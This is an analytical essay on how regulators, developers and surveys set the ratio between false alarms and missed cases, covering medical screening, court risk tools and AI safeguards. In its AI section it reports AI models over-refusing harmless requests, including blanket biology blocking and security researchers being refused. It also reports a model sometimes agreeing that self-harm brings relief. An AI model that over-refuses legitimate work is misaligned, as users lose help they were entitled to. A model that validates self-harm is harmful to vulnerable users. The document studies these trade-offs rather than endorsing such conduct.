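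If European standards don't set how many false alarms are as bad as a missed melanoma, the Act leaves that decision to the individual provider. People who defend leaving the work to standards bodies often say that these bodies will fix the procedure and stay out of questions of value. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who are not defending the arrangement, agree that European standards usually avoid such questions. But a provider has a more direct commercial interest in the answer than a committee full of industry experts, and it doesn't have to publish a draft for comment. People who object to industry's influence over the standards should therefore be even more worried about a standard that leaves R out.

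### Two lawful products with opposite weights

Suppose two companies sell the same well-calibrated model for detecting cheating in exams, but with different thresholds. The first worries about false accusations and treats one false alarm as being as bad as nine missed cases, so R = 1/9 and the threshold is 90%. The second assumes that a teacher will watch the recording before anyone accuses a student, so a false alarm takes up only a few minutes. It sets R at 9, which makes the threshold 10%. The table gives invented results for 10,000 exams, with cheating in 200 of them.

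| R | Threshold | Cheats caught | Cheats missed | Honest students flagged | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | 80 | 120 | 5 | 98.8% |
| 9 | 10% | 180 | 20 | 490 | 94.9% |

Both companies can show that their product does its task, justify their metrics and explain why they find the remaining risk acceptable, so both could probably meet a standard that prescribes only procedure. A market surveillance authority might object to either product, but it would have to argue for a different R with no figure in the Act to support it.

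The second company's reason for choosing R = 9 holds only if teachers watch the recordings before accusing anyone. If they are too busy and treat each flag as proof, 490 honest students face an accusation. The company can require a review in the instructions for use, and the university would then have to carry it out.

The second product is 98 times as likely as the first to flag an honest student. A university could work this out before buying if both companies declared their specificity. If the first company instead declares 98.8% accuracy and the second 90% sensitivity, both figures are correct, but the university can't tell from them how many honest students each product will flag.

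## Who sets the weights for general-purpose models?

The developer of a general-purpose language model has to weigh missed cases against false alarms for every dangerous subject its users might bring up, while a company that sells exam-monitoring software weighs them for a single task. It is a missed case if the model helps someone plan a cyberattack, and a false alarm, which developers call over-refusal, if it won't explain a blood test to a nurse. So far the developers choose the balance themselves, and the laws for the most capable models mostly require them to publish how they manage the risk.

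### What developers measure

Developers usually test a model on one set of harmful requests and another set of requests that sound risky but are harmless. They publish the results in a "system card" when they release the model. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The figures are for the models alone, without the extra filters that both companies run alongside them.

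| Model and subject | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, all subjects, no added instructions | 5.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, all subjects, consumer app | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Fable 5.1, self-harm, no added instructions | 0.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, self-harm, consumer app | 0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, severe biology risks | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, severe biology risks | 0.2% | 2.2% |

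Anthropic gives the model in its consumer app standing instructions about safety. These instructions remove about nine-tenths of the unsafe answers, but they also lead the model to refuse roughly one in 300 harmless test requests.

OpenAI describes the increase in biology over-refusals between its two models as slight, although the rate doubled. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare severe requests are. If they make up one in 10,000 biology requests, then among a million requests the newer model gives about 5.5 fewer unsafe answers and refuses about 11,000 more harmless requests. That is about 2,000 needless refusals for each unsafe answer avoided, compared with about 20 if severe requests make up one in 100. Both companies choose hard test questions, so error rates in actual use are probably lower.

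Even 2,000 needless refusals may be worth accepting to prevent one unsafe answer that could help someone build a weapon. A missed case is only one such answer, though, and OpenAI thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If one missed request in a million leads to an attack, and the attack is as bad as ten billion needless refusals, then R is 10,000. The exchange is still worth making, but by a far smaller margin than the size of the catastrophe suggests.

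The labels in these tests also reflect value judgements. In one of Anthropic's test conversations, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately grades harshly and flags many answers like this as failures, even when they discourage drug use. A charity that runs a needle exchange might count the same answer as a success. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the earlier Opus 5 on harmful requests came from questions about illegal drugs, so Fable 5.1's apparent decline depends partly on Anthropic's decision to grade harshly.

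Tests that use single questions also miss much of what can go wrong when a model responds to users about self-harm. In longer simulated conversations, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of cases without added instructions, and in 94% with the app's instructions. The sample was small, and the first figure has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, but 60% is still far below the model's near-perfect scores on single questions. In some of the longer conversations, it tended to agree that self-harm can bring relief, even while discouraging it.

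Academic researchers often combine missed cases and false alarms in one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses F1, counting refusals of harmful requests as true positives. If the best achievable F1 is 0.9, a model reaches it by refusing any request with more than a 45% chance of being harmful. That threshold treats answering a harmful request as about 1.2 times as bad as refusing a harmless one (R = 1.2), a ratio hardly anyone would choose for questions about pathogens.

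*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the model with the highest rate, Airavata, still complied with 11.70% of the harmful requests. Some models distinguish the two kinds of request better than others, so a developer with a poor model can reduce both errors at once. After using up those improvements, the developer has to choose between reducing one error and reducing the other. For example, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more.

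An average rate can also hide arbitrary treatment of individual users. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that the usual over-refusal tests score each prompt separately, so they can't show whether a harmless rewording would have changed the answer. A model may refuse one student and answer another who has the same question, because the first wrote "kill" and the second wrote "stop".

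### Partial answers and weaker models

A developer can make false alarms less harmful by training a model to give a limited answer instead of refusing. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it explained that a strict choice between helping and refusing works poorly for "dual-use" subjects, where the same knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. It now trains its models to give "safe completions", which can answer such a question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail.

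Allowing a model to give a vague answer, as well as a full answer or a refusal, creates a second decision threshold. Suppose a needless refusal does 1 unit of harm and a needlessly vague answer does 0.3, while a full answer to a harmful request does 100 and a vague one does 10. If the model can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse whenever the chance that the request is harmful is above about 1%. If it can also answer vaguely, it should answer fully below about 0.33%, answer vaguely from there up to about 6.5%, and refuse above that.

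People whose requests fall between 1% and 6.5% now get some help, but those whose requests fall between 0.33% and 1% now get a vague answer instead of a full one. If a test counts only outright refusals, over-refusal will appear to fall even if most of the change is harmless users getting less detail.

Anthropic uses a "fallback" when a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens conversations) flags a request to Fable: a less capable Claude model answers instead. This is less annoying than a refusal, so the company can justify flagging more harmless requests.

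Flags can also go to a human reviewer without interrupting the user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after it responds. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. The comparison doesn't count misuse that both systems miss. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, there would be about 13 false flags for each correct one. That seems acceptable for a list that reviewers read in order of priority, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

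Checking who the user is can reduce both errors. OpenAI gives approved security teams wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders write code that demonstrates a software flaw to confirm that the flaw is real. On a test of this task, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under the programme. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts that look risky.

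R can be the same for everyone. A request from a verified hospital security team is less likely to be malicious, so it can fall below a threshold that the same request from an anonymous user would exceed. The burden shifts to legitimate users who can't get verified, such as a self-taught researcher with no employer to vouch for them.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Sometimes a developer must choose safeguards for a whole model before it knows how dangerous the model is. Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The company admits that it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model has crossed that threshold.

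The evidence on whether Fable 5.1 had crossed the threshold was mixed. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions where experts averaged 0.22. But on a DNA design test, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third expert gave it zero. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold and kept treating it "conservatively", as if it had.

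This puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe. Here a missed case is a dangerous model released without safeguards, and a false alarm is a harmless model released with safeguards it doesn't need. By the threshold formula, a company that leaves the safeguards off only when it is 99% sure the model lacks the capability is treating a missed case as at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. "We can't rule it out" includes no percentage, so it implies a high R but not a specific value.

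Anthropic used the same reasoning in May 2025, when it switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI strengthened its biology safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the threshold it had set, and now applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks.

The best-documented case is the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. It expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Anthropic wrote that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Accepting the false alarms therefore gave people who wanted to use Fable for something other than biology earlier access to it.

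That is a good argument for launching with a crude filter, but it is weaker as a reason to keep one. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. People can now ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which makes Fable unsuitable for professional drug research.

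The 85% could have come from a better classifier, a lower R, or both. Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but it gave no miss rate for either version. Without both miss rates, an outsider can't tell whether giving biologists their answers back added some risk.

Anthropic has been more open about whom it blocks in cybersecurity. It sorts requests into four tiers and tries to block everything in the top two, although the second includes penetration testing, in which professionals routinely attack a client's systems with permission. It also blocks a large fraction of the third, low-risk tier as a "safety margin". Any block in the fourth tier is a mistake, because that tier covers plainly benign work such as debugging.

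Users complained of false alarms. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a research team at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it touched on security. Another security veteran said that the words "write secure code" set off the filter. By contrast, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that over 95% of sessions involved no fallback. If nearly 5% did, and one session in 1,000 contained a dangerous request, about 49 of every 50 sessions with a fallback were false alarms. The share of all sessions is also a poor measure of the burden on people who work in biology or security, since most users never raise either subject.

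On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The controls ended on 30 June.

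Anthropic's own tests suggested that the stricter filter prevented little harm, because weaker public models could find the same software flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check. The episode shows that a government can raise R without setting an error rate. Officials could threaten to keep the model off the market, while the programmers who would get the extra false alarms had no similar power.

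### What the frontier laws require

The legislation on these models sets no such rate either. The EU AI Act's accuracy requirement covers only high-risk systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the Act's duties for their models. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must write "systemic risk acceptance criteria" for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, usually as a series of capability levels. The companies decide whether their model meets those criteria, and may release it only if they judge the risk acceptable.

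The code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests and for safeguards that people might get around. The company chooses the width of the margin but must justify it in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. Most regulators require less than this from the provider of a melanoma detector. An official could use the report to ask why Fable's biology margin is as wide as it is, but the code sets no maximum rate of unsafe answers or needless refusals for the official to compare it with.

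California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and what it does when a model reaches them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how likely such harm must be before a company has to act, or how many harmless requests the company may refuse to prevent it.

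New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties. The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed the ban. "Unreasonable" would have left R open, much as "appropriate" does in the AI Act, but a court could eventually have ruled on whether a company's choice was reasonable. A duty to publish a framework gives a court less basis for such a ruling.

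Outside auditors could fill part of the gap. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU code also calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is no riskier than one already assessed. The value of these checks depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who compares a company with its own framework can report that it skipped a promised test or misreported a miss rate. But if the framework says only that safeguards will be "robust", the auditor has no basis for objecting that a 3% miss rate is too high, let alone that a 2% over-refusal rate is.

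These laws also address only missed cases. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but needlessly refusing biology students doesn't count as one, however often it happens. This is sensible in one respect, because users who get needless refusals can complain or switch to a competitor, whereas the victims of an attack never chose the product. For the same reason, car buyers shouldn't decide how readily their brakes protect pedestrians. But switching helps only if a competitor refuses less, and the leading developers all worry about the same few subjects. An inexpensive remedy would be to require developers to publish their rates of missed cases and false alarms for each hazard, measured on the product as people use it.

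### Suicidal users and minors

Some newer laws require chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect such thoughts. Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum false-alarm rate.

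False alarms would be common even with a good detector. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among a million weekly users, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly flag 1,425 people and wrongly flag about 10,000.

The Californian law sets no limit on false alarms. That is probably fine, and matters less than it would for Ofcom's scanners, because the law requires only a referral message with a helpline number. The message takes a moment to read, so R might reasonably run into the thousands. If the operator called the police or a parent instead, a false alarm could do serious damage, and the same detector would need a much higher threshold.

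From July 2027, Californian operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The count includes both correct and false flags but not missed cases. An operator that doubles its referrals may have found twice as many people in danger, or may just have lowered its threshold for making them.

California also nearly adopted a rule with an infinite R. The bill, AB 1064, would have barred companion chatbots for children unless the product was not foreseeably capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm, a standard no language model can meet. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because it might have amounted to a total ban on minors using these tools. He explicitly judged that the false alarms would do too much harm.

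Applying rules for minors requires a second detector, for age, because a chatbot usually doesn't know how old its user is. SB 243 applies its extra protections for children only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, which also gives operators a reason not to find out. If knowing means being 95% sure, missing a child counts one-nineteenth as much as wrongly treating an adult as a child.

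OpenAI chose the opposite default, announcing in September 2025 that it would estimate users' ages and, when in doubt, give them the under-18 version of ChatGPT. For GPT-6 Astra, that means stricter limits on subjects like sexual content, eating disorders and romantic roleplay. A company that applied these limits to anyone with more than a 20% chance of being under 18 would set R at 4, which is 76 times the value implied by the 95% reading of "knows".

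If 10% of a million users are minors, and the age estimate catches 90% of them while misclassifying 10% of adults, the restricted group would contain 90,000 minors and 90,000 adults. OpenAI lets adults prove their age, which makes a false alarm less harmful and so supports a cautious default. Adults lose most if they have no suitable document or want to talk about something they would rather not attach to their name.

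## How can the people affected be asked for the weights?

When the FDA weighed missed cases against needless referrals for IDx-DR, it had no specific information on patients' perspectives. Asking patients directly for R, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed case, would probably not have helped much, because few people have such a number in mind. Researchers therefore use elicitation, in which they ask people structured questions about concrete trade-offs and work out R from the answers.

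### From choices to a cost ratio

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in a few known ways. Boone, Mallett and colleagues ran one on bowel screening by CT colonography, reported in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013). This scan is used to find cancers and polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Anyone with a positive scan then has a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel. The team analysed answers from 72 patients aged 55 or over, who had come to a hospital for unrelated scans, and from 50 professionals, including surgeons, radiologists and nurses.

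Participants chose between a standard scan, with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity for cancer, and an "enhanced" scan, with 95% sensitivity and a specificity that varied from question to question. Each question showed the expected results for 5,000 people, 10 of whom had cancer, so the enhanced scan always found one more cancer.

| Specificity of the enhanced scan | Extra cancers found | Extra false alarms |
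|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 250 |
| 70% | 1 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 1 | 2,250 |
| 10% | 1 | 4,250 |

Someone who chooses the enhanced scan at 70% specificity but not at 50% will accept 1,250 extra false alarms to detect one more cancer, but not 2,250. That person's R is between those two numbers. The median R was 1,250 for the professionals and 4,250 for the patients.

The patients' figure is also the highest the survey offered. Twenty-seven patients and three professionals chose the enhanced scan however many false alarms it raised, so the survey could not establish the most they would accept.

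Both groups set R far lower for polyps. The published medians are 22 for patients and 6 for professionals, measured in false alarms per extra polyp found. Those figures were calculated as if all 5,000 people screened could receive a false alarm, but a quarter of them were assumed to have polyps. Excluding those 1,250 people lowers the medians to 16.5 and 4.5.

### Do the patients mean it?

Participants learned that about 1 in 500 colonoscopies perforates the bowel. At that rate, 4,250 extra colonoscopies for each extra cancer found would cause eight or nine perforations. The professionals' median number of extra colonoscopies would cause two or three.

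Another way to check the answer is to see what else it implies. If colonoscopy misses nothing, sending all 5,000 people straight to it would find the 1.5 cancers that the standard scan misses on average, but would add about 4,740 needless procedures. Anyone with an R above about 3,160 should therefore prefer to skip the standard scan and give everybody a colonoscopy. Some patients may want that, but it would have been worth asking them.

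The answers also depended on how strongly the survey presented the harms. The program showed extra slides about what could go wrong to participants who accepted even the lowest specificity, and about a third of them then changed their minds. Someone who reads a leaflet with one line about perforation might well give a higher R than someone who has seen those slides.

Boone and colleagues kept the people who wouldn't trade, arguing that researchers should not ignore strongly held beliefs. They also found no significant difference between answers given to a radiologist and to a psychologist. Those are fair replies, and using the median avoids inventing a number for the people who never switched. But the gap between patients and professionals remains. Professionals know more about what happens after a positive scan, while patients undergo it. The patients were also older and had left school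 earlier, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from values and how much from understanding.

### Why other surveys give other numbers

An older survey of 479 American women without a history of breast cancer seems to support a high R (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2000, *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*). Of these women, 63% would accept at least 500 false alarms for each life that screening saves, and 37% would accept at least 10,000.

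Boone and colleagues cite this result as 500 false alarms for one extra cancer found, but the women were asked about lives saved. Finding a cancer doesn't always save a life, because many cancers that screening finds would have been curable later or are incurable anyway. If finding ten more cancers saves one life, then 500 false alarms per life saved is 50 per extra cancer found.

A recent British experiment produced a much lower number. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,018 adults in two samples. Each person answered nine questions about an unnamed cancer, and each question offered a choice between two screening programmes and no screening. The programmes differed in five respects, including deaths prevented, false positives and false negatives, all given per 1,000 people over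 a lifetime of screening.

So many things change at once that there is no single point at which someone switches. The team therefore fitted a model that gives each programme a score, and people are more likely to choose the programme with the higher score. In both samples, one more missed cancer lowered the score by 0.022 and one more false alarm lowered it by about 0.002. Eleven extra false alarms lowered the score about as much as one extra missed cancer, which makes R about 11. The published coefficients are rounded, so the true ratio could be between about 9 and 15.

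| Survey | What people get in return | False alarms they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Boone, patients | one more bowel cancer found | 4,250 (median) |
| Boone, professionals | one more bowel cancer found | 1,250 (median) |
| Schwartz | one life saved | 500 or more (63% of women) |
| Dennison | one death prevented | about 135 to 150 |
| Dennison | one fewer missed cancer | about 11 |

Differences in survey design probably explain much of why the British public appeared hundreds of times more worried about false alarms in the newer survey than in 2013. The newer survey listed deaths separately, so a missed cancer represented only the false reassurance and delay, whereas in the bowel survey it also represented the possible death. The surveys also offered different ranges of false alarms, from 200 to 500 per 1,000 people in one and up to 4,250 per 5,000 in the other, and people may take a survey's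 range as a hint about what is reasonable.

A regulator can use an R from a published survey in a rule only if the survey defines a missed case as the rule does and describes what happens after a false alarm. Even then, the regulator would be wise to ask two groups, offering each a different range of numbers. If their answers changed with the range, the regulator would know not to trust the exact figure.

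People who help to design a survey can also change what it measures. Dennison and colleagues consulted members of the public, who recommended leaving out the harms of screening. The team kept the harms but removed three questions that tested understanding, because respondents found them intimidating and some gave up. The researchers therefore can't tell whether people gave false alarms little weight because they don't mind them or because they didn't understand them.

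### When the average hides a disagreement

Dennison and colleagues also grouped respondents by their patterns of choices. About two-thirds chose screening almost regardless of the harms, and roughly a quarter weighed benefits against harms. The rest had less clear priorities, though in one sample false positives mattered a lot to them.

The team then used its models to predict whether people would accept a programme that had all the harms of screening but prevented no cancers or deaths. In each sample, the model of average preferences predicted that people would turn it down, but the largest group, two-thirds of the respondents, would probably have accepted it.

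Most people's willingness to accept useless screening doesn't show that a health service should offer it. They may have wanted the reassurance of a negative result, or not believed that a programme could be useless. Dennison and colleagues conclude that policymakers have to check the evidence of benefit themselves, because most people who receive an invitation won't. The result also weakens the case for taking R from an average. In this survey, R = 11 is a compromise between people who give false alarms almost no weight and people who give them a lot, and it may not match any one person's view.

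Opinions about AI split in a similar way. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 802 Australians of screening age. The largest group, 42%, strongly opposed AI, while 40% cared most about its accuracy and 18% had other concerns. The team estimated that introducing AI against the community's preferences could reduce participation by up to 22%. More cancers would then be missed, and tests of the software would not count them because the women who stayed away would have no mammograms.

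The Australian survey described accuracy as the share of radiologists that the AI could beat, so respondents didn't need to understand sensitivity and specificity. But nobody can calculate R from their answers, because a respondent who wants the AI to be "more accurate" than all radiologists hasn't said whether it should find more cancers or call back fewer healthy women.

### Asking people who have had a false alarm

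People who have never had a false alarm may underestimate how bad it is. Only 8% of the American women thought a mammogram could harm a woman without breast cancer. But of the 76 women who had had a false positive themselves, 39% would tolerate 10,000 or more false positives per life saved, almost the same share as in the whole group.

For *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram* (1990), Gram, Lund and Slenker interviewed 126 women in Norway who had received a false alarm. Eighteen months after the screening, 29% reported anxiety about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women whose result had been negative. Seven women called the false alarm the worst thing that had ever happened to them. Eight of the 30 women who had had a biopsy had pain in the breast. Even so, 98% said they would attend another screening.

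The evidence on how long the distress lasts is mixed. The *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes two European studies in which women were still worse off three years later, and an American one in which the anxiety had gone within a year.

These results answer well the worry that patients tolerate false alarms only because they haven't experienced them, but they don't carry over easily to other detectors. A woman who attends screening risks a false alarm for a chance that the same test will save her life. The father in San Francisco whose photographs of his son led to a police investigation got nothing comparable from the scanner, and neither does a defendant who stays in jail because a program wrongly predicted a missed court date. In such cases, it matters much more whether the survey includes the people who bear the false alarms.

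### Patient preferences at the FDA

The FDA has accepted evidence from such surveys, which it calls "patient preference information", for over a decade. In *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*, a talk for device makers, the FDA economist David Gebben dates the idea to 2012 guidance, which explained that patients differ in how much risk they will tolerate. In 2015 the agency considered a preference survey when it approved a nerve stimulator for obesity. The device had missed the main weight-loss target of its trial, so it was useful to know whether patients would accept its risks for a smaller benefit.

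FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), announced on 30 March, replaces guidance from 2016. The old version dealt mainly with the decision to approve a finished product. The new one also covers earlier and later decisions, such as how to design a trial or enforce the rules, and applies to the simpler clearance route that the makers of IDx-DR used for their updated version. A company could therefore survey people with diabetes before its trial and use the answers to propose minimum values for sensitivity and specificity.

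The guidance is not binding, and companies decide whether to submit a survey. A company that learns from a survey that its patients hate false alarms could leave the survey out of its application. The FDA has also funded its own preference studies, which are a better source for a standard that several competing products must meet.

### From patients' values to a trial's error rate

Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, and various co-authors have used preference surveys to calculate how often a trial should be allowed to reach the wrong conclusion. The errors concern the whole product, so a false positive means approving a device that doesn't work, and a false negative means rejecting one that does.

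Regulators usually limit only the first error directly, by requiring a result that a useless device would reach by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, call that figure "purely arbitrary" and replace it with the one that minimises the expected loss to patients:

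expected loss = P(useless) × α × L₁ + P(works) × (1 − power) × L₂

Here α is the false positive rate, and power is the chance that a trial of a working device succeeds. L₁ is a patient's loss from a wrong approval, and L₂ is the loss from a wrong rejection. Both come from a choice experiment in which people with heart failure weighed a risk of death or complications against extra years of life and easier movement. Raising α lets more useless devices through but also increases power.

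For a trial with 600 patients in each arm, the best significance level (α) was 3.2%, which gave a power of 83.2%. At the conventional 2.5%, the same trial would have a power of about 80.3%, by the usual normal approximation. Raising α to 3.2% would therefore lead to the approval of about 7 more of every 1,000 useless devices and about 29 more of every 1,000 that work. If the device is as likely to work as not, the higher α is worthwhile as long as a wrong approval is less than about four times as bad as a wrong rejection.

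Six companies that make heart devices helped pay for the study, and several co-authors worked for them. The FDA also contributed money and staff. The companies could benefit from a looser limit, which is a reason to check the survey's wording carefully. But the method doesn't always favour the industry. The heart-failure team found that the best limit could be stricter than 2.5% for riskier devices and more cautious patients.

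Patients with Parkinson's disease gave even more divided answers. Researchers received 2,752 completed surveys about a hypothetical device to treat the disease (Clinical Leader, 2018). Hauber, Mange and colleagues (2021), in *Parkinson's Patients' Tolerance*, found that patients would accept substantial risks to improve their symptoms, but that tolerance varied with age, walking ability and experience of such devices. Chaudhuri, Ben Chaouch and colleagues, in *Use of Bayesian decision analysis to maximize value*, then calculated the best α, which is usually limited to 5%, for different groups. It was between 4% and 10% for patients who had had deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and between 0.2% and 4.4% for those who had not.

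A regulator can set only one limit for a trial, so someone still has to decide whose answers count. Patients with an implant know what living with one is like, but they are also the ones who were willing to have brain surgery. If the new device is mainly for people without an implant, the stricter limit based on that group's answers seems the better guide. Unlike the fixed 5%, the method makes this choice visible.

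### When officials name the ratio

American courts and probation agencies have sometimes stated R before anyone built the software. Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, asks the officials who will use a forecast how much worse one error is than the other, then fits the model to their answer. A tool published in 2009 to forecast killings by people on probation or parole in Philadelphia used a ratio of ten false alarms for each missed killer.

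For missed court dates, by contrast, the officials considered false alarms worse than misses. In *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court*, Berk, Bleich and colleagues (2018) describe a large city where about 40% of released defendants failed to return to court. A false alarm could keep a defendant who would have returned in jail, and the jails were short of space. The team therefore treated a false alarm as twice as bad as a miss (R = 0.5), which it describes as broadly consistent with what the stakeholders wanted.

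Under the threshold formula, R = 0.5 means flagging only people with more than a 67% risk of not appearing. A conventional model with that threshold flagged 8 of 500 defendants, 6 of them correctly. Berk and colleagues considered this almost no help and preferred a more flexible model, which flagged 124 people in a test set of about the same size, 67 correctly and 57 wrongly.

The officials considered a false alarm twice as bad as a miss, and by that ratio the flexible model did more harm than good. Its 67 correct flags were worth 33.5 false alarms, but it raised 57, so the court would have done better to release everybody. The team had picked a model that made about two misses for each false alarm, which treats a ratio of costs as a ratio of errors. Only 54% of the people it flagged failed to appear, while the stated costs require 67%. The conventional model did slightly more good than harm,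 since its correct flags were worth 3 false alarms and it raised 2.

We can find this problem only because the team published the ratio, R, which is probably the best argument for Berk's approach. The approach is weaker in its choice of people to ask. The reason given for R = 0.5 was a lack of jail space, which is a cost to the authorities. A defendant would presumably have mentioned losing a job or being away from their children, and might have chosen a much lower R.

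The ratio also depends on how the court responds to a flag. Berk and colleagues cite research in which written reminders reduced missed court dates, many of which seem to result from forgetfulness, transport problems or childcare. If a flag led to a reminder instead of jail, a false alarm would cost only the price of a letter, and R could be far above 1. The officials called their ratio "highly provisional", which was sensible while they were still considering alternatives to jail.

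Police in Durham, England, made a similar choice for the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). They developed it with Cambridge criminologists, including Geoffrey Barnes, a co-author of the court study. HART rated people in custody as high risk if it predicted they would commit a serious offence within two years, moderate risk if it predicted a less serious one, and low risk if it predicted none. The developers called an underestimate of risk a "dangerous" error and an overestimate a "cautious" one. They designed the model to favour cautious errors, in line with the police's view that dangerous ones were worse.

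With three ratings there are six possible errors, so a single R can't describe the weights. Errors called "cautious" can also harm the person being rated. People with a moderate rating could join Checkpoint, a programme that let them avoid prosecution if they kept to an agreement. Someone whom HART wrongly rated high instead of moderate lost that chance. Police and researchers weighed these errors, but people in custody had more reason than either group to care about being rated too high.

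Russell explains why officials may favour false alarms when left to themselves. If they release someone who then hurts a person, the whole community hears about it, while the harm from needless detention falls on many separate people and few others notice. Russell wants people from the affected communities to join the discussion. That wouldn't settle how to weigh the two costs, but the discussion would include someone who has seen the harm a false alarm does.

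### Letting an algorithm choose the questions

A choice experiment gives everyone roughly the same questions, many of which reveal little about a particular person's weights. In metric elicitation, which Gaurush Hiranandani and colleagues proposed in 2019, an algorithm picks each question based on the person's previous answers. For each question, the person sees the error counts of two classifiers and says which is better.

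Suppose the algorithm is being used to find a doctor's R for the clinic with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition. It could start with systems B and A from the earlier example and then try other thresholds.

| First option | Second option | The doctor prefers | R must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 missed, 45 false alarms | 5 missed, 180 false alarms | the second | above 9 |
| 5 missed, 180 false alarms | 2 missed, 300 false alarms | the first | below 40 |
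| 5 missed, 180 false alarms | 4 missed, 200 false alarms | the second | above 20 |

Three answers have narrowed R to between 20 and 40. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so greater precision requires few extra questions. The method extends to more than two kinds of error and to different weights for different groups, where people would find it very hard to state the weights directly.

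The mathematical guarantee allows for wrong answers only when the person finds the two classifiers nearly equal, but people also misread questions and change their minds. In the Australian survey on AI and breast screening, 74% of respondents gave the same answer when Pearce and colleagues repeated a question. If everyone slips equally often, about 15% of answers are slips, and fewer than one person in five would get through ten questions without one. An early slip is especially harmful in a halving search, because every later question then covers the wrong range. Choosing between two pairs of error counts should be easier than answering the survey's questions, which had six features to compare, but an algorithm meant for the public should still repeat some questions.

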